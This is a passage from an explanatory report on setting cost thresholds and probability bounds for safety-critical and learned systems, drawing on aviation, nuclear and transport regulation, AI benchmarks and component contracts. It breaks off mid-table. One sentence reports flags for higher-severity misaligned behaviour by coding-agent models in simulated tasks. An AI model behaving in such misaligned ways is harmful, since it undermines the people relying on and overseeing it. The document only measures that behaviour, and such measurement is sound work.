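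Designers can also calculate a threshold from physics. A robot that moves at 2 m/s, takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.5 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking. A designer might therefore count an episode as a failure if the robot gets closer than 1.5 metres to a person in its path. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance becomes 2.5 metres. Thresholds like these depend on testable assumptions, and new injury data or a brake test can show that a limit is too lax.

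Other thresholds only make a task precise. A pendulum at 44° is hardly safer than one at 46°, but "upright" needs a limit. For three running robots, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) sets the speed limit at half the top speed each reached after ten million steps of training with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. This limit is a real obstacle to high reward, but it isn't based on the speed at which a robot would hurt someone, and it would have been higher if training had produced faster robots.

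By convention, Tetteh and Fleming used a budget of 25 per episode in every task. This permits 25 steps above the speed limit in the running tasks, and 25 violations of any kind the task counts in navigation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of these costs depends on the task, so the same budget can allow quite different amounts of danger.

Li and colleagues set a separate limit on average cost for each task, using 5 for three running tasks and 20, 35 and 40 for navigation tasks called Goal, Push and Button. When they tried 20 everywhere, the return of an algorithm trained on the true costs fell from 4.8 to 1.8 on Push and from 9.0 to 2.6 on Button. Every method did so badly on those two tasks that the results no longer distinguished good methods from poor ones. Scaling the limit with difficulty keeps a benchmark informative, but it would be a strange way to set a safety requirement because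 it permits the most violations where they are hardest to avoid.

The limit also affects the behavior a policy learns. On HalfCheetah, where the cost measures speeding, the same algorithm had an average cost of 4.8 under a limit of 5 and 20.8 under a limit of 20. Its return was about 7% higher under the looser limit.

Finally, analysts choose some thresholds arbitrarily. Deglurkar and colleagues use c = 0.02 for their driving system and note that a designer can choose such values arbitrarily. They use c = 0.4 for the tracking error of a system that looks for vehicles on a runway. The driving cost is the cost of the car's path minus the cost of the path it would have taken if it had known where the nearest road user was going. If distances are in metres, a cost of 0.02 means that the car passes two centimetres closer to that road user than it would have with this knowledge. They also use 0.02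 as the threshold for their weighted driving score, where it can't be read as a distance. Arbitrary thresholds do no harm when demonstrating a method, but a regulator would need a reason for the number.

### When the cost misses the harm

Even a well-founded threshold can give too little protection if many outcomes fall just below it, which training for return encourages. Suppose a car must keep two metres from cyclists and learns to pass at 2.05 metres on most trips because that saves time. A crosswind that pushes it ten centimetres closer would turn most trips into failures. A test in calm weather would not reveal this risk if it counted only passes closer than two metres, but it would if it also counted passes closer than 2.1 metres.

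A cost may also not measure harm at all. The relative driving cost is zero if the car passes a cyclist at ten centimetres and would have done so even with perfect foresight. The cost for the runway system is the absolute difference between the estimated and true probability that an object exists. Missing a real vehicle therefore has the same cost as detecting one that isn't there, if the errors are the same size, though pilots would probably much rather abort a landing unnecessarily than hit a vehicle.

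The same change can improve one reasonable cost and worsen another. When Deglurkar and colleagues made a planner keep further away from other road users, its distance-based cost improved, but its weighted driving score got worse because the car strayed from its lane and its goal. Such a change could make the car meet a tail bound on the first measure but violate one on the second.

Where nobody can write the harm down as a formula, designers can learn a cost from human judgments. In the method that Li and colleagues studied, people compare pairs of episodes and label each episode as safe or unsafe, and a model learns a cost that should be above zero for the unsafe ones. The experiments used simulated tasks with a known true cost, so the team could check the result:

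| Task | Limit on true average cost | True cost, standard model | True cost, modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, the learned average cost ended close to its limit of zero on all three tasks, so training appeared to have worked, but the true cost was well over its limit. According to Li and colleagues, the model ranked episodes correctly but underestimated how bad the worst ones were, which lowered the learned average. Their modification pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes further above zero.

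A tail bound with its threshold at zero would avoid that error, but the model would have to put nearly all episodes on the right side of zero. Li and colleagues report accuracies of 80% to 87% for the two models, which suggests that mistakes would be more common than the failures a bound of 0.05 permits.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a company compares two delivery robots under a bound of α = 0.05, where the cost is the value of the goods a robot breaks in a shift. Robot X breaks goods worth 30 in 10% of shifts, goods worth 45 in another 2%, and nothing otherwise. Robot Y breaks goods worth 15 in 6% of shifts, goods worth 200 in another 4%, and nothing otherwise.

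| Threshold c | P(C > c), robot X | P(C > c), robot Y | Which passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 10% | neither |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | only Y |
| 40 | 2% | 4% | both |
| 100 | 0% | 4% | both |

Raising c only enlarges the allowed set, so X cannot pass while Y fails at any higher threshold. But the order of the exceedance probabilities does reverse, so a company that buys the robot with the lower probability would choose Y at c = 20 and X at c = 40. Anyone who sets c after seeing the results can therefore decide which robot ranks first, which is a good reason to fix c before testing.

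Designers can make the choice of c less decisive by reporting P(C > c) over a range of thresholds. X's exceedance probability drops from 12% to 2% at a cost of 30, so whether X passes depends on which side of 30 c falls. Y's stays at 4% from 15 to 200, so Y passes throughout that range, but the flat stretch also shows the high-cost failures that a single threshold at 20 would hide.

The curve contains the average too. When costs can't be negative,

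E[C] = ∫₀^∞ P(C > t) dt,

so the area under the curve is the expected cost, which is 3.9 for X and 8.9 for Y.

Milosevic and colleagues use a similar curve, which they call a violation-depth profile. They assume that an episode has a fixed small chance of stopping at each step. Up to a constant factor, the profile shows the probability that the accumulated cost has reached a level b when the episode stops, plotted against b. They also prove that one number calculated from the curve, an average that gives large costs exponentially less influence, can stay the same while the mean cost grows without limit. A designer who reports only that number could miss a very large change in the tail.

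### Harm scores for language models

MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, grades language models by the share of their responses that violate its safety rules. According to *AILuminate* (2025), a system earns the top grade, Excellent, if at most 0.1% of its responses do. In the terms of a tail bound, a violating response costs 1, any other response costs 0, and α is 0.001. MLCommons set 0.1% as its "current ideal" and didn't derive it from an estimate of the harm that the allowed violations would do. The rules for classifying responses serve as the equivalent of c, because they determine how bad a response must be to count as a violation. MLCommons also gives a separate grade for each type of hazard.

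The lower grades depend on a reference system. A model with at most half the reference's share of violating responses is Very Good, one with 1.5 to 3 times that share is Fair, and one with at least 3 times that share is Poor. A model that violates the rules in 2% of responses would be Very Good against a reference with 4% but only Fair against a reference with 1%.

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The severity at which a flag counts as "higher" corresponds to the threshold c, but a ratio between two models isn't enough to determine whether either meets a tail bound. For example, if Sol had drawn such a flag in 1% of tasks and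 Astra in 0.5%, both would fail a bound of 0.1%.

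## How do designers choose the probability bound?

A probability of 10⁻⁶ means little to most people until they multiply it by the number of runs. If a company's cars make 10 million trips a year, and each trip exceeds the cost threshold with probability 10⁻⁶, the expected number of failures is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10 per year.

The average of ten failures a year holds whether or not trips fail independently. If they do, the count will lie between 5 and 16 in about 94% of years, and only about one year in 22,000 will pass without a failure. A company that wants to average one failure every ten years has to hold the probability of failure on each trip to 10⁻⁸. If its fleet then grows tenfold, it will average one failure a year.

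A passenger's risk does not depend on the size of the fleet. Someone who takes 500 trips a year with α = 10⁻⁶ has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a failure that year. If one failure in 100 kills the passenger, the yearly risk of death is 5 × 10⁻⁶. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people own one, there will be about one death per century. If 10 million do, there will be about 100 deaths a year, although the risk from each car is the same.

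So a designer can work back to α from the number of failures that society will put up with, or from the risk that one person should have to bear. In the passenger example, a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the yearly risk of death gives

α = 10⁻⁶ / (500 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per trip.

If a designer limits a fleet to one expected failure a year, the bound on the probability of failure per trip is 10⁻⁷ for a fleet making 10 million trips a year and a looser 10⁻⁶ for a fleet making one million. The designer still needs a reason for choosing one failure a year.

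### Past accidents and aviation's 10⁻⁹

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more failures can put the aircraft in.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
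|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The word "about" allows some leeway, and for the last two rows the FAA is prepared to accept three times the figure as close enough. Each row resembles a tail bound at a different threshold, but it applies to each failure condition separately, not to all conditions of that severity together. The European rules have the same structure. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", and EASA's guidance equates this with a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

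The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that the systems of a new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which they considered impractical. Instead they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

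10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

All three inputs were rough. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the probability limit, its systems alone would cause accidents at the rate the regulators had started with for all causes combined.

The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. The numerical limit fits this definition when each condition is considered separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. Over those hours, a single condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, but 100 such conditions would together cause about nine accidents.

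The FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable record in service. That record supports the method as a whole, and the probabilities are only one part of it. The method also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and the FAA accepts a low calculated probability as grounds for an exception only in very narrow circumstances.

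This rule protects against errors in the calculation. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. EASA goes further in its guidance on flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. Under that guidance, a double hydraulic failure does not normally count as extremely improbable, "regardless of probability calculations".

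### Comparison with risks people already face

Nuclear regulators had no long record of severe accidents, so they compared reactors with other dangers. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several attempts to set a bound. In 1973 the staff of the Commission's predecessor suggested that serious reactor accidents should occur less than once per million reactor-years. In 1976 an advisory committee proposed the same figure for accidents with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

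The policy that the Commission adopted in 1986 uses ratios. An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents of at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For cancer deaths among people within ten miles, the limit is 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first limit comes to

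0.001 × (1 / 2,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

The Commission chose 0.1% because it expected people near a plant to have no special concern about a risk that small. It added that exceeding the ratio would not necessarily make the extra risk significant. So the ratio has some margin, but the argument gives no reason to choose 0.1% over, say, 0.3%.

The advisory committee had also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. In 1980 it cited an estimate that pollution from coal kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what a 1,000-megawatt plant produces in 14 months at full power. For a nuclear plant with the same output, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Because such a limit depends on the competing technology, a reactor can go from acceptable to unacceptable without any change to its design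 if that technology becomes cleaner.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe two such comparisons for public transport. In Germany, engineers start from the risk of death from work, machines, transport, sport and similar activities among children aged 5 to 15, the age group in which it is lowest. They put this risk at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and a new transport system may add at most 5% of it, or 10⁻⁵ per year. The limit applies to each system separately, so someone exposed to twenty new systems, each at its limit, would face double the original risk.

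The French rule requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, so it allows risk to shift from some people to others. If human-driven taxis kill eight passengers and two pedestrians a year, and automated taxis would kill three passengers and six pedestrians, the automated taxis meet the rule because total deaths would fall from ten to nine, even though pedestrian deaths would triple.

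### Who chose the risk?

People accept much higher risks when they take them voluntarily. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that builds this into the limit on a person's yearly risk of death:

P(failure) × P(death given failure) ≤ β × 10⁻⁴.

The factor β is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living behind a flood defence and 0.01 for living near a factory. If a flood kills 10% of the people it reaches, the flood defence may fail with a probability of at most

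0.1 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per year.

The value of 0.01 for factories gives the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for homes and schools near hazardous sites. A constant risk of that size over a lifetime shortens life expectancy by about a day.

An automated car puts both passengers and pedestrians at risk, but only the passengers chose to ride in it. Under this proposal, the limits for the two groups could differ by a factor of 100, so a single α for "collisions" would be too strict for one group or too lax for the other.

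The Dutch advisers took the values of β from accident statistics, on the theory that these reflect the risks society has come to accept. But the statistics measure how much risk people bear, which is only partial evidence of how much they accept. Some climbers underestimate the danger, and some people live on a flood plain because they can't afford to move.

Designers of automated cars can also ask people what risk they would accept. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which half of the respondents would accept automated vehicles with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". The paper doesn't give a time period or define a crash. If the figure means deaths per person per year, it is about an eightieth of the 4 × 10⁻⁵ that TU Delft gives for Dutch traffic deaths. The public would then be demanding far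 more safety than the French rule, which would require only parity with human drivers. The other half of the respondents wanted a stricter limit or would not have accepted the vehicles at all.

Parity also requires a fair comparison. An automated taxi that operates only in good weather on wide streets should have a lower failure rate than the average human driver, whose trips include storms and country lanes. To find out whether the software drives better than people, an engineer would need the human failure rate on the same kind of trips.

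### Reducing risk below the limit

Once a system meets a tail bound, the bound gives the operator no reason to reduce failures further, as in the rockfall example. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) addresses this by dividing risk into three regions, which Haugen and Rausand summarise. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Risk below a much lower level is broadly acceptable, and nobody has to look for improvements. Between the two, the operator has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting further safety measures unless they cost far more than they are worth.

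To apply this test, an analyst needs a value for a prevented death, which is about 25 million kroner in Norwegian transport planning. Suppose a safety measure would lower the yearly risk of death by 10⁻⁵ for each of 1,000 people. It would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, a benefit worth 250,000 kroner. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure if it cost more than that a year. HSE recommends multiplying the benefit by 10 when the risk is close to the upper limit, so the operator could then refuse only if the measure cost more than 2.5 million kroner a year.

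Regulators' numerical limits can therefore differ more than the levels of safety they produce. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The Dutch limit line for industrial sites, at 50 deaths, is 10⁻³ / 50² = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is 500 times stricter. But the British figure is the top of the middle region, where operators must still make every safety improvement whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The two requirements could lead to similarly safe plants, depending on how strictly inspectors enforce that duty.

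American nuclear regulators considered a similar scheme and then narrowed it. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee's 1980 proposal paired each upper limit with a lower goal, and would have required further spending of up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. The Commission's 1983 trial policy called for cost-benefit analysis to stop once a plant met all the numerical objectives, so below those levels of risk it worked like a plain tail bound and required no further reduction.

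The middle region is useful for a learned system because the designer doesn't have to know in advance how safe the system could become. A fixed α that is ambitious today may be easy to meet in three years, whereas a duty to adopt reasonable improvements becomes stricter as better methods appear. However, inspectors may disagree about whether a measure is "reasonable", because that depends on judgement.

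### What analysis can establish

Haugen and Rausand advise that a criterion "must be possible to meet". It also matters whether anyone can show that a system meets it. Testing alone can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since even 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts.

The advisory committee took this limitation into account when it chose 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as its goal for a large-scale melting of the fuel. It thought that a much lower frequency would be hard to demonstrate with high confidence, because of sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures. It therefore left the figure at 10⁻⁴ and added a separate limit on the probability of a large release of radioactivity after a melt. In 1987 it recommended that this probability be less than one in ten. A plant that only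 just met both would have a large release about once in

1 / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 100,000 years,

ten times as often as the guideline of one in a million years that the Commission had proposed for large releases. To satisfy that guideline as well, the plant had to do better on at least one of the two.

Calculated probabilities can also change a lot without any change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of nuclear regulation, gives the example of Watts Bar in Tennessee. The original calculation put an accident there at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, a plant with the same reactor design and owner. Recalculation reduced the factor to two. If Sequoyah's figure had been 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, Watts Bar's would have fallen from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which misses a goal of 10⁻⁴, to 4 × 10⁻⁵, which meets it.

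When analysts disagree, a regulator has to decide which number to compare with α. The 1986 policy uses the mean of the estimates, which gives pessimistic analyses a lot of influence. If nine equally credible analyses put the yearly probability of a fuel melt at 10⁻⁵ and a tenth puts it at 10⁻³, the mean is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴. The plant misses the goal of 10⁻⁴, although nine of the ten estimates are well below it. The mean is the right number for someone who gives each analysis equal credence and wants the probability of a melt next year, but it lets a single outlier determine whether the plant meets the goal. The Commission asked for a description of the uncertainty alongside the mean.

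Software is harder, because a program has no wear or corrosion from which to calculate a failure rate. The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, correspond to probabilities of failure. But *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) points out that the standard's part on software doesn't require quantifying them. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, doesn't either. Both rely on a sufficiently rigorous development process to make software failures rare enough. The FAA also relies on development controls for complex electronics and software. For software, α therefore mostly determines how much care the developers have to take, and nobody verifies the number. For learned components, Kaindl and Kramer want to go further and calculate a bound on the error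 rate, which an engineer could then compare with a tolerable rate of hazards.

He and colleagues propose setting α to whatever bound on the failure rate engineers can prove. The engineers would then improve the system, prove a smaller bound, and repeat until the remaining risk is small enough for large-scale use. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but as a way to set the requirement it has the same flaw as a cost budget that scales with task difficulty, since what counts as safe would depend on the system's performance. A Norwegian standard that Haugen and Rausand cite guards against this by requiring acceptance criteria before the risk analysis begins. Engineers can combine the two approaches by reporting the bound they can prove and putting the system into service only when that bound is no higher than a limit chosen beforehand.

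### Dividing the bound among hazards

Most systems can fail in several ways, and different teams usually work on each. If hazard i pushes the cost above the threshold with probability αᵢ, and the list of m hazards is complete, then

P(C > c) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ.

This inequality, the union bound, holds however the hazards are related, because an episode with two hazards counts once on the left and twice on the right. If the shares add up to α and every team keeps to its share, the whole system meets the tail bound.

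The more often hazards occur together, the more of the allowed probability the method leaves unused. Suppose α = 0.05 and the designer allots 0.005 to each of ten hazards. If no two ever occur in the same episode, the probability that at least one occurs is exactly 0.05. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.049, so proving independence would gain the designer almost nothing. If all ten occur in the same episodes, perhaps because each needs an icy road, it is only 0.005. The system is then ten times as safe as the specification required, and the designer could have allowed each hazard a probability of 0.05.

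Equal shares can also waste money when some hazards cost more to reduce than others. Suppose that reducing the probability of hazard i to αᵢ costs kᵢ / αᵢ, so that halving the probability doubles the cost. The cheapest division makes kᵢ / αᵢ² the same for every hazard, because otherwise the designer could save money by moving a little probability from one hazard to another. The shares are therefore proportional to √kᵢ. With α = 0.01, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 9, equal shares of 0.005 cost 200 + 1,800 = 2,000. Shares of 0.0025 and 0.0075 give the same guarantee for 400 + 1,200 = 1,600, a fifth less.

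The same arithmetic can divide a national limit among sites. The Dutch advisers wanted the mean number of deaths per year plus k standard deviations to stay below 100β for the whole country, with k = 3. If N independent sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people, the standard deviation is about n√(Np), and the mean is small by comparison when accidents are rare. Solving for p gives

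p ≤ (100β)² / (k²N n²).

Each site's allowance is inversely proportional to the number of sites, as it would be under the union bound. With N = 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the allowance is 10⁻³ / n², which is the Dutch limit line. n is squared because the calculation uses the standard deviation.

Safety limits are easy to get around when they cover each hazard but not the total. Norway's petroleum regulator allows each type of accident to impair a platform's main safety functions less than once in 10,000 years (10⁻⁴ per year). With ten types, the total can approach once in 1,000 years. An analyst who split one type into two would raise the permitted total by another 10⁻⁴ per year without changing the platform. The aviation limit has the same weakness, since it applies to each failure condition and the count of 100 conditions was assumed.

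A regulator may also want to stop one hazard from using up most of the total. In 1985 the nuclear advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical objective. This limits the effect of a bad estimate. If a hazard's true probability is five times the calculated one, a hazard calculated at 10% of the objective actually takes up 50%, and the plant may still meet the objective, but one calculated at 90% takes up 450%.

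A design may meet the limit on total probability and still not comply. In a worked example, the FAA lists seven combinations of failures that each lead to the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per 2.5-hour flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just within the limit. The design does not comply, though, because it breaks separate limits on faults that can go unnoticed for more than one flight. One combination includes a hidden fault with a probability of 0.004, four times the maximum. In another, the hidden fault is rare, but once it exists, the aircraft depends on a part that fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice what the FAA permits in that situation. These limits protect people on flights that already carry a hidden fault, much as a separate bound for fog protects people on foggy days.

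### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can cause harm through how people use them as well as through their own mistakes. A developer could limit this harm directly with a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability that a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills many people. A risk threshold has the form of a tail bound. A capability threshold instead describes something a model can do, so reaching it doesn't imply any particular probability of harm. A developer can require stronger safeguards for models that reach it. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, which GPT-6 Astra reached in 2026, is a capability threshold.

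The MLCommons limit of 0.1% applies to the probability that a response violates its safety rules, not the probability of an injury or a loss. The number of violations it allows also depends on how many prompts a model receives. A model that received a million prompts a day like those in the test could violate the rules 1,000 times a day and keep its top grade.

In principle, a developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose the developer accepts an added probability of 10⁻⁴ per year of a mass-casualty attack, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. By the union bound, it is enough if the model raises each group's chance of success by at most

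10⁻⁴ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The capability threshold would then be the level of skill at which the increase reaches that size. But no experiment with volunteers could detect an increase of five in a million, and nobody can count the attempts in advance. If there could be anywhere from 2 to 200 groups, the permitted increase ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Older industries have left some hazards out of their numerical limits because they could not estimate the risks. According to the NRC history, the 1983 goals did not cover sabotage or the diversion of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. The Commission said it would keep them very low by other means. The FAA exempts some emergency cabin equipment from its probability limits because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can determine how likely each scenario is. It requires particular design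 features or reliability demonstrations instead. A capability threshold that triggers a fixed set of safeguards is closer to the FAA's rule for cabin equipment than to its 10⁻⁹ probability limit.

A capability threshold also somewhat resembles the nuclear goal for fuel melts, which limits an intermediate event that is easier to estimate than deaths. But nuclear engineers could estimate how often a melt would lead to a large release, so they could translate a limit on melts into a limit on large releases. Without a comparable estimate for AI, a developer can't tell whether a capability threshold corresponds to a yearly risk of 10⁻² or 10⁻⁶.

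The case for stating a number anyway is that every release involves accepting some risk. Before the nuclear goals existed, regulators judged that plants posed "no undue risk" without addressing how safe was safe enough or quantifying the remaining risk. The advisory committee acknowledged in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but argued that numerical goals would provide a yardstick for that judgement. If an AI developer published its figure, outsiders could object to it, compare it with what other industries permit, and ask whether the allowances for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control add up to a tolerable total.

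However, a number that nobody can check may do more harm than good. According to the history, there was no method for quantitatively assessing the safety of ordinary reactors until a landmark study in 1975, and even with such methods, the estimates for Watts Bar changed greatly. Reactor analysts can at least break a meltdown into failures of pumps and valves, and there are records for many of these, but attackers choose their methods and adapt to safeguards, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do with a new model. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the threshold, and the result would look more rigorous than openly admitting ignorance.

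These objections are strong against using a calculated probability to approve a release, but much weaker against setting a limit on risk, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of the current risk. The nuclear regulators temporarily separated the two in 1983, when they adopted their goals for a two-year evaluation and barred their use in licensing. The staff compared the goals with several past decisions and found that they generally agreed, though the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. AI developers could run a similar trial by publishing a risk threshold and a range of estimates with each release decision, while still making the decision on other grounds.

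## How does a bound on the whole system become a requirement on one learned component?

The teams that build a car's detector, planner and controller each need a requirement that they can check on their own part. A tail bound on the car's cost doesn't give them one. Dividing α among hazards doesn't either, because one hazard can involve several parts. A car may hit a cyclist because the detector missed her, the planner left too little room, or both.

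### Accuracy is not enough

Two errors of the same size can have very different consequences, so requiring a minimum accuracy from the component may not be enough. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a motor that keeps a pendulum upright using a neural network's estimate of the pendulum's angle. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians (about 11°) to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards vertical. If the network estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. A score that depends only on the size of the error is the same for both estimates.

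The timing of an error also matters. In the same paper, a camera system looks for other aircraft so that the plane can climb or descend to avoid them. Missing an aircraft does the most harm when there is just enough time left to avoid it, because detecting it any later would not prevent the collision. Corso and colleagues trained a detector with extra images from such moments and a penalty for risky errors. In 1,000 simulated encounters, it had 37% fewer near mid-air collisions than a detector trained in the usual way. Adding only the extra images reduced them by 33%.

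A component can also pass all its own tests and still stop another component from working. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, simulated a warehouse robot whose position estimate is accurate at rest only if the robot turned at less than 1 radian per second in the two seconds before it stopped. A controller that spun at 1.2 radians per second passed every test that used a perfect position estimate in place of the real one. In the full simulation, it parked the robot 0.26 metres from the dock in all nine episodes, and each time the robot reported that it had docked. The controller had met its requirement to bring the estimated position to the dock, but the estimate was not guaranteed to be accurate after a fast turn.

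### Contracts and the missing component

An assume-guarantee contract makes such conditions explicit. It is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is a guarantee the component must meet whenever A holds. For the localization software, A is that the robot turns slowly before a stop, and G is that the estimated position is accurate to within 5 centimetres when the robot is at rest. If the robot turns too fast, the contract does not require this accuracy.

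Suppose that every component except the controller already exists. The whole system has a contract (A_sys, G_sys), and the existing components together have a contract (A_rest, G_rest). The controller's contract is then the quotient of the two:

- It assumes that A_sys holds and that the other components keep their contract.
- It guarantees G_sys and A_rest.

This is enough because, in any run where A_sys holds and the other components satisfy their contract, the controller's assumptions are true. It therefore ensures both G_sys, the system's guarantee, and A_rest, the conditions that the other components need. People who write a task description by hand tend to leave out A_rest, which in the docking example includes the limit on turning.

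*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes the quotient as the largest contract for the missing component that ensures the system meets its guarantee. Any other such contract is at least as strict, so the quotient leaves the component's designer the most freedom.

Damera and colleagues tested 384 candidate controllers for a robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres away from a worker. Of these, 112 met a requirement that covered only the robot's mission, but 88 of those 112 broke the system's requirement when the other components were as inaccurate as their contracts allowed. Twelve controllers met a requirement derived from the quotient, and all 12 were safe.

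It also rejected at least 12 safe controllers, because it had to be stricter than the quotient itself. The controller receives only a reported distance from the worker, which may be 0.30 metres too large and 0.4 seconds old. At full speed, it has to keep a reported distance of about 1.6 metres to ensure a true distance of 0.40 metres. The difference allows for both errors, small tolerances, and the movement of robot and worker during the delay.

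These contracts specify guarantees that must hold on every run, and a learned detector can't meet such a guarantee every time. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, therefore gives a contract a probability of being satisfied. This probability can be high even if the component often fails when the assumption holds, because a run also satisfies the contract when the assumption fails. If the assumption holds in only 2% of runs and the component violates its guarantee in half of those, the probability is still 0.99.

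### Splitting the failure probability into cases

Deglurkar and colleagues let the component's promise concern a distribution over runs (a hyperproperty). They consider systems whose components work in sequence, such as a predictor followed by a planner and a controller. To derive a requirement for the predictor, they sort runs by two variables. The first, z, is the type of scenario, for example whether another road user is near. The second, l, describes how the predictor did, for example how large its error was and how much uncertainty it stated. The law of total probability then gives

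P(C > c) = Σ_z Σ_l P(C > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z).

The first factor is how often the system fails in a given scenario when the predictor behaves in a given way, so it describes the planner and the controller. The middle factor, P(l | z), is how the predictor behaves in that scenario, and the last is how common the scenario is. Engineers estimate the first and last factors from data and require the whole sum to stay below α. Only P(l | z) is still unknown, so the inequality is a requirement on the predictor. It serves as the quotient because it combines the system's guarantee with a description of the other components.

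Consider a detector that feeds a tracker, with α = 0.05 and a single scenario. The detector attaches a confidence to each detection, and it is calibrated if, for instance, detections with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose the system fails in 2% of runs in which the detector is calibrated and in 30% of runs in which it is miscalibrated. If p is the share of runs with miscalibration, the requirement is

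0.02(1 − p) + 0.30p ≤ 0.05,

so p can be at most 0.03 / 0.28, or 10.7%. Now suppose a better tracker lowers the 30% to 10%. The limit on p rises to 0.03 / 0.08, or 37.5%. A detector that is miscalibrated in a fifth of runs is unacceptable with the first tracker and acceptable with the second, although nobody has changed it.

Measuring how often the rest of the system avoids failure in miscalibrated runs allows a higher p. Counting every such run as a failure would have been simpler, but it would have limited p to 3.1%.

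The same inequality shows when work on the detector is pointless. This is so if the system would exceed the bound even with a calibrated detector, say by failing in 6% of runs, or would meet it even with a miscalibrated one, say by failing in only 4%. Perception mattered little in the model used in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), where it failed with a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and the accident risk depended almost entirely on how often the driving policy failed. Perception failures in that range can add at most 10⁻⁴ to the probability of an accident, even if every one causes a crash.

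With several scenarios, the component can trade mistakes in one against mistakes in another. Suppose the system has these failure rates:

| Weather | Share of runs | Calibrated detector | Miscalibrated detector |
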